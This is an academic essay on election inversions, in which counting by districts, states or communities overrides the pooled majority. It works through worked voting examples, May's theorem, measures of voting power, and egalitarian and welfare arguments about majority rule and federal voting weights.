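# When counting by communities overrides the overall majority: defect or legitimate federal choice?

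## How counting by units can reverse a majority

Many political systems count votes in two stages. Officials first count the votes inside each unit, which can be any group with its own tally, such as a state, a canton, a parliamentary constituency, or a national or cultural group. A second count, based on the units' results, then decides the outcome. Britain forms its parliamentary majorities and the United States chooses its president this way. This report calls the method unit-first counting. The alternative is to count all the votes together, and the option with more than half of them is the pooled majority. The two methods usually agree. When unit-first counting goes against the pooled majority, political scientists call the result an inversion.

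Some people think an inversion wrongs voters because the count treats some votes as worth less than others. Others think it can be a proper result, because a union of distinct communities owes something to the communities as well as to the individuals in them.

In *Which Majority Should Rule?*, Wodak (2024) imagines 55 voters in five districts of 11, choosing between Blue and Red. Blue has 37 supporters and Red has 18. Two ways of distributing these voters among the districts give opposite results.

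| | A | B | C | D | E | All votes | Districts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spread: Blue | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 37 | 3 |
| First spread: Red | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Second spread: Blue | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 37 | 2 |
| Second spread: Red | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

Only two people have moved. The lone Red supporter in B and one of the Blue supporters in C have traded places. Nobody has had a change of mind and the totals are the same, yet a 3–2 win for Blue has become a 3–2 win for Red. Blue's extra vote in B is useless, since Blue already held B. The vote it gave up in C was the one that carried C. (This sensitivity to who votes where breaks a condition called anonymity, on which exchanging the votes of any two people never changes the result.)

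*Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2011) measures the size of an inversion by its majority deficit, the number of votes by which the losing side outnumbers the winning side. The deficit is zero in the first spread and 19 in the second, in an electorate of 55.

Red's 18 votes are also the fewest with which Red could have won. It needs three districts out of five, and six votes out of 11 in each, and in the second spread it has exactly that and not a single vote elsewhere. For *m* units of *k* voters each, with both numbers odd, the smallest winning share of all votes is

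¼ × (1 + 1/*m*) × (1 + 1/*k*).

With five districts of 11 voters, the smallest winning share is just under 33 percent. With 101 units of 1,001 voters, it is 25.3 percent, or 25,551 votes out of 101,101. As units grow in number and size, the figure falls towards a quarter, because the winner needs only just over half of the votes in just over half of the units. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2010) calls this the 25%–75% rule and, in *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College*, traces it to a remark E. E. Schattschneider made in 1942. The rule gives a lower bound that no real party reaches, since that would require winning just over half the districts by one vote each and getting no votes in the others. But a party with any share between a quarter and a half can win if its votes are distributed favourably across the districts.

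Avoiding inversions requires more information than who won each district, so a different way of combining the five verdicts would not help. Suppose that Blue had won A and B by 6–5 and lost the other three districts by 0–11. The verdicts would be the same as in the second spread, two for Blue and three for Red, but Red would lead by 43 votes to 12. A rule that uses only the verdicts must give both elections the same winner, so it goes against the pooled majority in one of them. Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, credits Christopher Chambers with a general version of this result, published in 2008, for two-stage rules that are neutral between the candidates.

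### Two departures from pooling

Unit-first counting ignores the margin of each win. In the second spread, Blue wins A and B by 11 votes each and Red wins C, D and E by one vote each, but all five wins count equally. Adding up the margins gives Blue 22 and Red 3. The difference, 19, is Blue's lead in the pooled count, because the margins in the units always add up to the margin in the whole. Wodak describes a weighting by margins that gives A and B a weight of 1.7 each and the other districts 0.55 each, so Blue wins by 3.4 to 1.65. A simpler repair is to average the districts' vote shares. Blue has all the votes in A and B and five elevenths in each of the others, which averages 67 percent, the same as its share of the whole electorate. The two figures always match when the units are equal in size.

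Counting by units can also reverse a majority when the units differ in size. Suppose three units vote Yes or No on a proposal. The large one has 100 voters, who favour it by 60 to 40. The two small ones have 10 voters each, who oppose it by 6 to 4. Yes wins 68 of the 120 votes but loses by two units to one. Yes would also lose if the units' vote shares were averaged, because its shares of 60, 40 and 40 percent have a mean of just under 47 percent. The reversal here comes from giving equal weight to units of very unequal size, which gives each voter in a small unit ten times the weight of a voter in the large one.

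When units differ in size, a side can also win with less than a quarter of the vote. If all 100 voters in the large unit of the same three-unit example vote Yes, No still wins two units to one, with 12 votes out of 120.

Miller calls the effects of discarding margins "distribution effects" and the effects of weights out of proportion to the votes cast "apportionment effects". To separate them, he imagines a system of perfect apportionment, in which each unit's weight is exactly proportional to the number of votes cast there. In such a system, a candidate who wins 55 percent of the weight has carried units that cast 55 percent of the votes, but may have received fewer than half of all the votes. Miller gives an example with nine voters in three equal districts. Candidate R wins two districts by 2–1 and loses the third by 0–3, and so wins the election with four votes against five.

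The departures can also combine. Wodak takes his first spread, in which Blue wins, and merges districts A, B and C into one district of 33 voters, where Blue leads 27 to 6. Red still holds the two small districts, so it wins 2–1 if the three districts count equally. The next table compares this case with the other two and shows the effect of each repair.

| Method of counting | Second spread (11, 11, 11, 11, 11) | Merged districts (33, 11, 11) | Unequal units (100, 10, 10) |
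|---|---|---|---|
| All votes pooled | Blue, 37–18 | Blue, 37–18 | Yes, 68–52 |
| Verdicts, units equal | Red, 3–2 | Red, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |
| Verdicts, units weighted by size | Red, 33–22 | Blue, 33–22 | Yes, 100–20 |
| Vote shares averaged, units equal | Blue, 67%–33% | Blue, 58%–42% | No, 53%–47% |

Averaging the units' vote shares, which restores the margins, removes the inversion in the second spread but not in the unequal units, while weighting units by size corrects the unequal units but not the second spread. Either change is enough in the merged case, so the inversion there depends on ignoring both margins and size. Averaging vote shares *and* weighting them by size would give the pooled winner in every column, since that is equivalent to pooling the votes.

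Proportional representation keeps most of the information about margins, but it can still reverse a majority if a seat takes fewer votes to win in some places than in others. *Election inversions, coalitions and proportional representation* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2011) gives a hypothetical example of a country in which a large region has 96 seats and a small one has five, and each region allocates its seats in proportion to its votes. Party A wins the large region by 975,000 votes to 925,000 and takes 49 seats to B's 47. In the small region, A gets 1,000 votes and B gets 50,000, so B takes all five seats. Overall, A has 976,000 votes to B's 975,000, but B has 52 seats to A's 49. There are about 19,800 votes per seat in the large region and 10,200 in the small one. Kurrild-Klitgaard calls this the Federal Paradox, because a federation that over-represents its small members is prone to it.

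An inversion can also happen when the electoral map favours neither side. When the leader in each unit takes that unit's whole weight, a steady rise in national support adds to a candidate's total in jumps, and the decisive unit will hardly ever change hands at exactly 50 percent of the national vote. Miller shows this with the American presidential election of 1988, which the Democrat Michael Dukakis lost heavily. If one adds the same number of percentage points to his vote in every state, he still loses the election with between 50.00 and 50.08 percent of the national two-party vote. Miller finds a similar band, just above or just below 50 percent, in every two-candidate presidential contest since 1828. Its average width is about three quarters of a percentage point, excluding a hypothetical two-party version of the 1860 election.

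The cause of an inversion matters to the dispute over whether it is a fault. A federation that gives small and large members equal weight does so deliberately and can offer a reason, good or bad. When districts are equal in size and the inversion arises because one side's supporters are more favourably distributed, it is much harder to say whose standing the result reflects. Defenders of counting by communities can reply that if a community decides as a body, a vote of 51 to 49 settles its position as fully as a vote of 90 to 10. But this reply requires the units to be real communities, and districts that a commission drew to equalise numbers usually are not.

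### The history of the idea

Mill raised this worry before the formal work on it began. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he complained that the elections of his day gave power to "a majority of the majority", who might well be a minority of the whole. In his example, every constituency elects its member by a small majority, and Parliament then passes a measure by a bare majority. Nearly half of the electors voted for losing candidates and so had no part in the decision. Nearly half of the rest elected members who voted against the measure. That leaves not much more than a quarter of the electorate represented by members who voted for it, the same bound as in the formula above.

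Mill also considered the reply that an opinion which loses in one place wins in another, so the results roughly balance across the country. He thought this was roughly true of the narrow electorate of his time, but expected it to fail once the whole population could vote. His remedy was Thomas Hare's system of proportional representation, which would let voters in different places combine to elect a member.

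According to Miller, the first theoretical work on inversions came in 1948, when Kenneth May tried to calculate how often they should happen. Social choice theorists, who study the logic of voting rules, mostly discuss the problem as the referendum paradox, a name Hannu Nurmi gave it in the late 1990s. Kurrild-Klitgaard reproduces Nurmi's example. Three million voters elect 200 members of parliament, one for every 15,000 voters, and face a Yes-or-No question. No leads by 8,000 to 7,000 in 167 constituencies, and everyone in the other 33 says Yes. A referendum would pass the proposal with about 55 percent of the vote. Paradoxically, parliament would reject it by 167 to 33 if every member followed the majority of his or her own constituents. *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* (Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues, 2014) applies Nurmi's term to federations, where representatives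 of separate states or regions can reach a decision that a direct vote of the whole union would have reversed.

Philosophers came late to the subject. In 2024 Wodak wrote that he knew of no work in political philosophy that discussed election inversions or the referendum paradox by name.

### Three uses of units

The phrase "counting by communities" covers three rules that give the units different powers. Under an equal-weight rule, the units alone decide the outcome and each counts equally, as seats do in the House of Commons. Under a population-weight rule, the units also decide alone, but larger units count for more. The American Electoral College comes close to this, although it guarantees even the smallest state three electoral votes. Wodak insists on separating these two rules because writers who accept majorities of districts seldom say which one they mean. Under a concurrent-majority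 rule, a proposal passes only if it wins both a majority of all votes and a majority of the units.

The outcome can depend on how the units are weighted. Suppose the votes in the three units of 100, 10 and 10 voters are reversed, so that the large unit opposes a proposal by 60 to 40 and each small unit favours it by 6 to 4. The proposal now has 52 votes for it and 68 against. An equal-weight rule enacts it by two units to one, although most voters oppose it. A population-weight rule rejects it by 100 to 20, but such a rule does not always agree with the majority. If the second spread of Wodak's voters is treated as a vote on a proposal that Red supports, a population-weight rule enacts that proposal even though two thirds of the electorate oppose it. Under a concurrent majority, neither proposal can pass, because neither has a majority of the pooled vote.

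With the original distribution of votes, the proposal has 68 votes in favour and 52 against but carries only one of the three units, so a concurrent rule, which requires a majority of both voters and units, blocks it. A minority of voters can therefore keep the existing law under this rule, but they cannot enact a new one. Only a rule under which the units decide alone can enact a proposal that most voters reject. How much this procedural difference matters depends on what the existing law does and to whom.

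Australia's constitutional referendums require a majority of all the votes cast in the country as well as a majority of the states, so the rule is a concurrent one. Wodak misclassifies them by using them to illustrate rule by a majority of districts. He notes that New South Wales and Tasmania count the same although New South Wales has sixteen times the population. That inequality is real, but because a national majority is also required, Tasmania's extra weight can only help to defeat an amendment that most Australians want, not to carry one that they do not.

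Mill's position becomes easier to understand with this distinction in hand. The same book that attacks a majority of the majority goes on to praise the American Congress, with one house that represents the states by population and another that represents them equally. Mill calls the arrangement exceedingly judicious, on the ground that a measure must have the approval of a majority of the citizens and also of a majority of the states. There is no contradiction. He objected to a minority that governs, and a second requirement on top of the majority's consent does not by itself create one. (Whether a majority in the House of Representatives really stands for a majority of citizens is another matter, since the House is itself open to inversions.)

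Wodak also leaves room for such arrangements, since his thesis is only that if the majority should rule, it should be the pooled majority. He describes federalism as a possible constraint on majority rule, and says his argument does not rule out a legislature in which the people's house shares power with the states' house. But he denies that a majority of districts is just another kind of majority, with an equal claim to the name. A federalist could accept this and still hold that in some unions the majority should not always have its way.

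## Political equality and the equal treatment of votes

People who think an inversion wrongs voters usually appeal to equality. *The Electoral College and Political Equality* (Edwards, 2023) states the everyday form of the complaint, that the American system favours some citizens over others solely because of the state where they vote for president. This complaint can be set out as an argument in four steps.

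1. When a common decision binds a group of people, they stand as equals in making it.
2. Equals have a claim to a rule that treats their votes alike.
3. Unit-first counting does not treat votes alike.
4. So when unit-first counting produces an inversion, it wrongs the majority that lost.

Most of the dispute is about the word "alike", since every inversion is wrong on some readings of it, but only a few are wrong on others. The claims about equality also need a defence.

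The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers two reasons for wanting people to have equal influence. One is that bringing your convictions to bear on public policy is a valuable activity, and everyone should have the same opportunity for it. The other is about status, since a person with less opportunity for influence stands in an objectionable relation to those who have more (Kolodny 2019, *What, If Anything, Is Wrong with Gerrymandering?*). In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) builds much of political philosophy on this second idea, that nobody should stand above or below anybody else.

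Some philosophers deny that unequal power necessarily means unequal status. *Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that political and social inequality are only contingently linked, and that unequal power is wrong mainly for other reasons. Bengtson, in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, argues that people can relate as equals even when their votes carry different weights, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones. If so, equal standing does not guarantee a claim to equal votes.

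John Rawls seems to have been ambivalent about equal votes. In *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, Estlund quotes him as saying that a breach of "one person, one vote" is perhaps the most obvious political inequality, but also that the basic test of any procedure is the justice of its likely results. Someone who takes the second remark seriously will have a strong presumption in favor of equal votes, but could accept unequal ones if the results were good enough.

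The first step also assumes that only individuals are parties to a common decision. A federalist may say that communities are parties too. Suppose for now that only individuals are. Does unit-first counting treat them unequally?

### May's theorem

Kenneth May, whose 1948 calculation began the formal study of inversions, published a theorem in 1952 that many people regard as the best argument for majority rule. The theorem concerns votes between two options and uses four conditions.

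- **Decisiveness:** whatever the votes, the rule yields a definite result.
- **Anonymity:** as before, exchanging two people's votes makes no difference.
- **Neutrality:** neither option has a built-in advantage, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** a shift of votes towards an option never makes it lose, and if the options were tied, the shift makes it win.

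May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. (He allowed a tie as a definite result. Wodak quotes a stricter version, for an odd number of voters, in which one option must always win.)

The 55 voters from the previous section show why. Under anonymity, the names and addresses on the ballots make no difference, so the rule can use only the totals. Suppose some rule lets Red win with 18 votes against 37. By neutrality, Blue must also win whenever Blue has 18 and Red has 37. If 19 Red voters then switch to Blue, Blue has 37 votes and Red has 18, and by positive responsiveness Blue must still win. But we assumed that Red wins with those totals. The same contradiction arises for any other losing total, so the side with more votes has to win.

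Unit-first counting with five districts of 11 voters meets three of May's conditions. It always produces a winner, it treats Red and Blue symmetrically, and extra support never hurts the winner. It fails anonymity, as the trade between districts B and C showed. May's case against unit-first counting with equal districts therefore depends entirely on whether voters have a claim to anonymity.

A concurrent-majority rule violates anonymity. If Blue is a proposal for change, it passes on the first spread of voters, with 37 votes and three districts, but fails on the second, with 37 votes and two districts. The rule also violates neutrality because it makes change harder than keeping things as they are.

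Kolodny thinks a voting rule can violate neutrality without violating equality. A two-thirds requirement in a referendum favours existing policy, but it gives each person the same opportunity as any other to bring about a change. He says people should have equal opportunity to influence decisions, but decisions themselves have no claim to an equal opportunity of being made. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to derive majority rule from equality alone, because the derivation above fails at its second step without neutrality.

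### Is anonymity too strict?

*Equitable Voting Rules* (2018) observes that writers on May's theorem have mostly left anonymity unquestioned. But several philosophers have rejected it in the debate about electoral districts. Kolodny points out that anonymity rules out district systems. The political theorist Charles Beitz makes a similar point with an example like the trade between B and C. A district map, he says, can violate this kind of symmetry across a whole jurisdiction, and he regards that as a structural feature of single-member districts. Most people think districts are at least permissible, so a condition that forbids them looks too demanding.

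Wodak answers that Kolodny and Beitz are wrong about what violates anonymity. The violation comes only when the side with the most districts wins overall, not from dividing people into districts or letting each district choose its own representative. A legislature could keep its districts and give extra seats to the party with the most votes, as the political scientist Arend Lijphart has suggested. In the second spread, two extra seats would turn Blue's 2–3 defeat into a 4–3 victory. This can require many seats (Germany needed 111 surplus seats in 2017), but it shows that districts can be compatible with anonymity.

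The reply works well for legislatures but much less well for a referendum or the election of a president, where there are no local representatives to keep. If the pooled majority always wins, the units' separate results no longer affect the outcome. Wodak accepts this for the National Popular Vote plan, under which enough American states to control the Electoral College would give their electors to the winner of the national vote. The Electoral College would still exist but would have no effect on who won. Wodak is therefore right that anonymity is compatible with districts, but it removes the power that defenders of counting by communities care about. They need a reason to reject anonymity that does not depend on the familiar benefits of having a local representative.

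Kolodny offers such a reason, or at least a challenge. He imagines two voters, one in a tied district and the other in a district that is nowhere near tied. Exchanging their votes changes the result, which anonymity forbids. But the voter in the lopsided district can apparently complain only that the other voter was decisive and he was not, and Kolodny doubts that anyone has a claim to be decisive.

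In the first spread, only the six Blue voters in C are decisive, because if any one of them had voted Red, Red would have carried C and the election. In the second spread, all 18 Red voters are decisive and none of the 37 Blue voters is. If inversions wronged people by distributing decisiveness unequally, the first result would also have wronged people, including 31 of the 37 who won.

Wodak's complaint need not rest on any one voter's decisiveness, though. He imagines a referendum that Blue wins on the first spread. The next year, officials redraw the districts at random and hold the vote again. Nobody has changed sides, yet Blue loses on the second spread. The 37 can fairly say that they lost for a reason unrelated to what anyone wanted. I find this argument hard to resist when the districts are arbitrary, though Wodak grants that a critic may call it question-begging. It is less compelling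 when the units are lasting communities. Officials do not redraw Tasmania at random, and people who think community membership matters will not agree that swapping voters between communities leaves everything relevant unchanged.

Some scholars use political parties to argue from equality among voters to rule by the pooled majority. McGann, Smith and colleagues argue that treating all individual voters equally in a partisan election requires treating the parties equally, and that the party with more votes must therefore get more seats. Kolodny denies that treating parties unequally means treating voters unequally. Suppose that, under a gerrymander, Democrats need 60 percent of the vote to win an assembly while Republicans need only 40. No rule assigns the parties these thresholds. The Republicans drew the map because they won earlier elections, and the Democrats would now have the advantage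 if they had won instead. On his view, the arrangement gives past winners a delayed benefit but does not give any citizen less opportunity than another.

Beitz also objects to the idea of a pooled majority itself. In many legislative elections, no candidate runs in the whole country. A vote in one district is a response to a campaign that people elsewhere never saw, so the national total adds up answers to different questions. Wodak replies that ballots usually name the candidates' parties and that many voters know little else about them. Besides, if the contests were unrelated, each district's majority would control who represents it and no majority would govern the country. In any case, the objection does not apply when every unit votes on the same proposal or the same two presidential candidates.

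### Equality of role

*Equitable Voting Rules* proposes an equality condition weaker than anonymity, under which a rule treats voters equally if it gives them identical roles. For any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate must put one in the other's place and never change a result. Equal districts meet this condition. Exchanging the entire populations of districts B and C puts a voter from B in the place of a voter from C. The two districts' results swap, and the overall winner stays the same. The units of 100, 10 and 10 voters fail the condition if they count equally, because no such rearrangement can put someone from the large unit into a small one.

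This captures something that anonymity misses. In the 55-voter case, no voter's place in the electorate is better than any other's before the votes are cast, and it seems natural to call that equal treatment.

But a minority can win even when every voter has the same role. In Miller's three districts of three voters, four people could defeat five. With 27 voters and another tier of threes, eight can defeat 19, and with 81 voters and one more tier, 16 can defeat 65. The paper proves that under rules of this general kind, the smallest winning group's share of the electorate can approach zero as the electorate grows. Anyone who thinks the 65 have a complaint must therefore want a voting rule to do more than give voters equal roles.

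### Equal power before anyone votes

Another way to compare votes is by their power. A vote is decisive if changing it would have changed the result. Kolodny measures a voter's opportunity for influence by the *a priori* chance of being decisive, which assumes that every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely, as if each of them had tossed a coin.

In the 55-voter case, a voter in a district of 11 decides the district only if the other ten split five to five. This happens in 252 of the 1,024 ways they could vote, a chance of about 0.246. The district then decides the election only if the other four districts split two to two, which has a chance of six in 16, or 0.375. The voter's chance of deciding the election is the product of the two, about 0.092. Under a pooled count, a voter is decisive if the other 54 people split 27 to 27, which has a chance of about 0.108.

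Unit-first counting therefore gives everyone equal power, but about 15 percent less of it. With many large units of equal size, the loss approaches a fifth. An egalitarian has no complaint about a loss that everybody shares, but someone who cares about absolute amounts of power might. *Having enough of a say* (2025) argues that if equality can justify "one person, one vote", so can the principle that everyone should have enough of a say. But it would be hard to show that 0.108 is enough and 0.092 is not.

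Unequal units give a different answer. Lionel Penrose worked out in the 1940s that, when people vote at random, the chance of deciding a unit's result falls with the square root of its size. For a unit of *k* voters, it is roughly

√(2/π*k*).

A voter's chance of deciding the unit's result is then about 8 percent in a unit of 100 and 0.8 percent in a unit of 10,000. If the two units have equal weight, each has the same chance of deciding the overall result, so a voter in the small unit has ten times the power of a voter in the large one. This is less than the hundredfold difference in weight per head, but it still fails Kolodny's test. The voters would have equal power only if the large unit were ten times as likely as the small one to decide the overall result.

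On this measure, an inversion in equal districts wrongs no one, but giving unequal units equal weights does treat people unequally. It disadvantages people in the larger units, whichever way they voted. In the example with units of 100, 10 and 10, Yes loses with 68 votes against 52. All 100 voters in the large unit, 60 Yes and 40 No, have less power than voters in the small units, so all of them have a complaint. That includes the 40 No voters, whose side won, but not the eight Yes voters in the small units, who belong to the losing majority. The complaint would be equally valid in a year when both methods picked the same winner.

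This means that unequal treatment does not necessarily wrong the majority. If equality means equal power, an inversion may draw attention to an unfair rule, but the unfairness lies in how the rule distributed power before anyone voted.

### How people actually vote

Because people do not vote at random, their real chances of deciding an election depend partly on how competitive their state is. Wodak gives the example of the 2022 American midterm elections, when voters in Georgia, Nevada and Pennsylvania were more likely to decide which party controlled the Senate than voters in California were. California is larger, but it is reliably Democratic, and a vote in a safe state has little chance of changing the result. If votes were pooled across states, the competitiveness of a voter's state would no longer matter. So if equal power means an equal real chance of deciding the outcome, it favours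 pooling even when the units are equal in size.

Kolodny ignores such facts because of what he calls the compossibility principle, which holds that whether people have an equal opportunity to do something should not depend on how any of them use that opportunity. You and I can have an equal opportunity to get a job even though my applying lowers your chances. Likewise, he thinks, my opportunity to influence an election should not shrink because my neighbours all vote the same way.

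He supports this with a small example. Apart from my vote, there are two votes for Yes and one for No. If I abstain, the two Yes voters are each decisive and the No voter is not. If I vote Yes, nobody is decisive, so everybody is equal. It would be absurd to treat that equality as a reason for me to vote Yes. The example also shows that pooling does not equalise actual decisiveness, at least in a very small electorate.

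Kolodny asks whose evidence would count if equality required citizens to have the same chance of being decisive in light of the evidence, rather than in the actual event. A newspaper's polling analyst a week before the election and a party strategist on the eve of it will give different probabilities, and it would be odd if citizens' equality depended on which of them we consulted.

Wodak rejects the compossibility principle for things that people can only do together. At a school dance, an unpopular child can moonwalk whatever the others do. But he cannot dance the rumba if nobody will dance with him, so his opportunity depends on how the other children use theirs. Influencing an election is like dancing the rumba, because a vote changes the result only in combination with other votes.

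The example shows that, in one ordinary sense, opportunities depend on other people's choices. It is less clear that the school has treated the child unfairly. It let everyone in and played the same music for all of them, and we may think that is the only opportunity to dance a school can owe them. Kolodny could say the same of an electoral system. I think Wodak's better answer is that the electoral system helps create the dependence. Whoever chose to count by state made a Californian's vote depend on the votes of other Californians in particular, and could have chosen otherwise.

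Even so, realistic power is no better than *a priori* power at identifying the losing majority. In the second spread, suppose everyone knew in advance that A and B were safe for Blue and that C, D and E would be close. The 22 Blue voters in A and B had little chance of deciding the election. But the 15 Blue voters in C, D and E had about as good a chance as their Red neighbours, and they lost too. So if the wrong is unequal power, only 22 of the 37 Blue voters suffered it.

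Wodak reports, without settling, another argument for the *a priori* measure. If the aim is to judge a voting rule and not a particular election, it makes sense to put information about current opinion behind a veil of ignorance. This has some appeal for a constitution that may last two centuries, since states that are safe today may later become close, but it has less when voting patterns are as durable as the constitution. Ingham and Kolodny acknowledge that an *a priori* measure does not distinguish members of a persistent minority from anyone else. That is a serious limitation in a union of national groups, where people often know generations in advance who will vote with whom.

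The choice of measure also affects the size of the inequality. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi, whom Wodak cites, tested the random-voting model against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, rather than its square root. If so, a voter in the unit of 100 has roughly a hundred times the power of a voter in the equally weighted unit of 10,000, instead of ten times. By either measure, giving very unequal units equal weight makes voters unequal. The measures give different results for safe and competitive units of the same size, and choosing between them requires showing whether voters are owed equality only in the rule itself or also in the circumstances where they use it.

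### Equal power or equal consideration

Perhaps political equality does not require equal power, however power is measured. A legislator has far more power than an ordinary voter, yet few people think this makes representative government a caste system. Several theorists base political equality on something other than equal power, and they do not all agree about inversions.

In *Political Equality* (1989), Beitz rejects what he calls "the simple view", that equality means equal opportunity to influence results. He thinks the terms of participation are fair when nobody has a reasonable ground for refusing them. A system gives citizens such a ground if it neglects their interests in public recognition as equals, fair treatment of their needs and well-informed deliberation. On this account, an inversion does not by itself show that a system is unfair. If the districts were drawn fairly and do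 some good, the 37 Blue voters may have no reasonable objection to losing occasionally. Kolodny, however, quotes Beitz's later view that partisan gerrymandering puts an unjustifiably large share of the burdens of a district system on the people it disadvantages.

Thomas Christiano also starts from status but reaches a conclusion much closer to Wodak's. He holds that institutions should advance people's interests equally and that people should be able to see that they do. In *The Rule of the Many*, he accepts anonymity as a requirement of equality, and Wodak counts him among those who regard inversions as undemocratic. When 37 people visibly lose to 18, it is hard for everyone to see that their interests are treated equally.

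In *Democratic Equality* (2019), James Lindley Wilson argues that citizens owe one another appropriate consideration of their judgements. He thinks equal power is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. People with equal votes may still have no hearing in public debate, and a decision can give everyone's judgement due consideration without dividing power equally. Wilson does not think that democracy always requires proportional representation, so he does not generally object to districts or to the occasional inversion they produce. But he does not accept unequal weights for the citizens of different states, and he thinks the United States Senate and the Electoral College urgently need reform.

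Beitz's approach offers the best starting point for defending those weights, because it depends on what can be said to the people who get less. In the case of the 100, 10 and 10, a constitution's defenders would have to explain to the 100 why their unit counts for no more than a unit a tenth of its size. Telling them that their judgement matters less would not justify this. The fact that the small communities would otherwise be outvoted on everything that matters to them might justify it, if that is true and a milder protection would not be enough. Arash Abizadeh argues that in such a case equality can itself require an unequal procedure. But the defence then rests on facts about those communities and their prospects, which an appeal to the equality of units, as if units were voters, does not establish.

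## Welfare and correct judgement as reasons for majority rule

Some defenders of majority rule care more about its results than about equal treatment. They argue that it gives the most people what they want, or that a majority is more likely than a minority to be right. Wodak thinks both arguments favour the pooled majority, because they depend on how many people are on each side, not on which districts those people live in. He is mostly right about welfare. But the argument from correctness has an exception that he barely discusses, and this exception is the best results-based argument for counting by units.

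### Giving the most people what they want

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a community should have to agree before a policy binds them all. His answer was a simple majority, provided that each member wants to get her way as often as possible and cannot foresee which policies will come up. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that this rule is uniquely best.

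Majority rule always picks the larger side, so it satisfies the most people in every vote and therefore on average. If everyone can expect to be on the smaller side equally often, it also gives each person her best chance of getting her way.

In the second spread of the 55 voters, a Blue win satisfies 37 people and a Red win satisfies 18. If everyone has the same amount at stake, the Red win is worse. Wodak asks why a Blue win that was best in the first spread would stop being best because two people traded districts.

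The difference is small on average if people vote at random. Among the 55 people, the pooled majority would then satisfy 30.5 on average, and a majority of the five districts would satisfy 30.0. This gap is the average majority deficit. Beisbart and Bovens find that, for an odd number of voters in equal units, it is largest when the number of units is near the square root of the population. Even then it grows slowly with the population, and their formula gives about 800 votes for an electorate of 100 million. But random voting produces only close elections. With 100 million random voters, the national lead would rarely exceed 20,000 votes, whereas Al Gore lost the 2000 American presidential election with a national lead of 543,895.

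### How much people care

But a Red win produces more total welfare if Red's 18 supporters have, on average, more than 37/18 times (about 2.06 times) as much at stake as the 37. That is possible, and a utilitarian would then want Red to win.

Unit-first counting doesn't measure how much voters care, though. Red's supporters care equally in both spreads but lose in the first and win in the second, so if the second result is better, it is only by chance.

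Other methods pick up some information about intensity. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* studies large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes some effort. People with more at stake are then more likely to vote, and the paper proves that majority rule picks the option with the greater total benefit. In one of its cases, the smaller side turns out at nine or more times the rate of the larger side and wins. Turnout in real elections also depends on habit and on who can get time off work, so it is only a rough measure of intensity. To the extent that turnout does reflect intensity, a pooled count uses that information better, because when units have fixed weights, extra turnout in a unit that a side already holds does not affect the result.

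A higher threshold can also help, if there is a general reason to expect that change hurts its opponents more than it helps its supporters. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, show that if opponents lose γ times as much as supporters gain, the threshold that maximises expected welfare is

γ/(γ + 1).

A change should need two thirds of the vote when γ is 2, and about 67.3 percent, or 37 votes out of 55, when γ is 2.06. So if the 18 are defending the existing law and have that much more to lose, a pooled vote with a high threshold can protect them wherever they live, without letting them impose a new law.

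Schmitz and Tröger (2010) find in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that when people's preferences are correlated, majority rule is sometimes worse for everybody than another rule. But their model treats all voters symmetrically, so this exception gives districts no special role.

A defender of units can better reply that stakes often vary by place. If a proposed dam would flood one valley, the valley's residents have far more at stake than anyone else. Barberà and Jackson's weights would reflect this, since a country gets more weight when its people care more. However, a constitution usually fixes weights for every question at once, and the valley has no special stake in next year's vote on tariffs. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that a person's voting weight should rise with her stake in the decision. Wodak notes that this is compatible with pooling,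 because one can weight the individual votes and still add them all together.

### The best weights for fixed units

Much of the work on welfare and voting concerns bodies like the European Union's Council of Ministers, where one minister votes for a whole country. Barberà and Jackson ask how much weight each country's vote should have to maximise the expected welfare of everyone in the union. They conclude that the weight should equal the expected surplus of supporters over opponents of that vote among the country's people. If a country votes Yes and its people favour Yes by 62 percent to 38, the surplus is 24 percent of its population.

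In their example, two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three. Each person is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of the others, and gains 1 if her side wins or loses 1 if it doesn't. There are 32 possible patterns of preference.

| Rule | Average total welfare | Patterns in which a minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| All votes pooled | 1.875 | 0 |
| Countries weighted equally | 1.75 | 2 |
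| Countries weighted by population | 1.5 | 6 |

Equal weights do better than population weights here, for a reason unrelated to the equal standing of countries. Population weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the large country decide everything, so the preferences of the two people in the other countries never affect the result. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, because the winning side in a country of three people leads by 1.5 votes on average. With those weights, any two countries can outvote the third, just as they can with equal weights.

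The best voting weights for larger countries depend on how much their people agree with each other. Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block has the same preferences, which are independent of those in other blocks. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and its internal disagreements partly cancel out. Its weight should then grow roughly with the square root of its population. With blocks of one million people, Germany's 83 million inhabitants get a weight of 7.3 and France's 59 million get 6.2. Such weights closely match those in the European Union's Nice Treaty of 2000. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, weights should be proportional to population, as the draft constitution of 2003 proposed.

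In *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (2007), Beisbart and Bovens compare this utilitarian aim with the egalitarian aim of equal expected welfare for each person. When interests within a unit are uncorrelated, square-root weights do best by both standards. When everyone in a unit has the same interests, weights proportional to population do best by the utilitarian standard, and equal weights do best by the egalitarian one.

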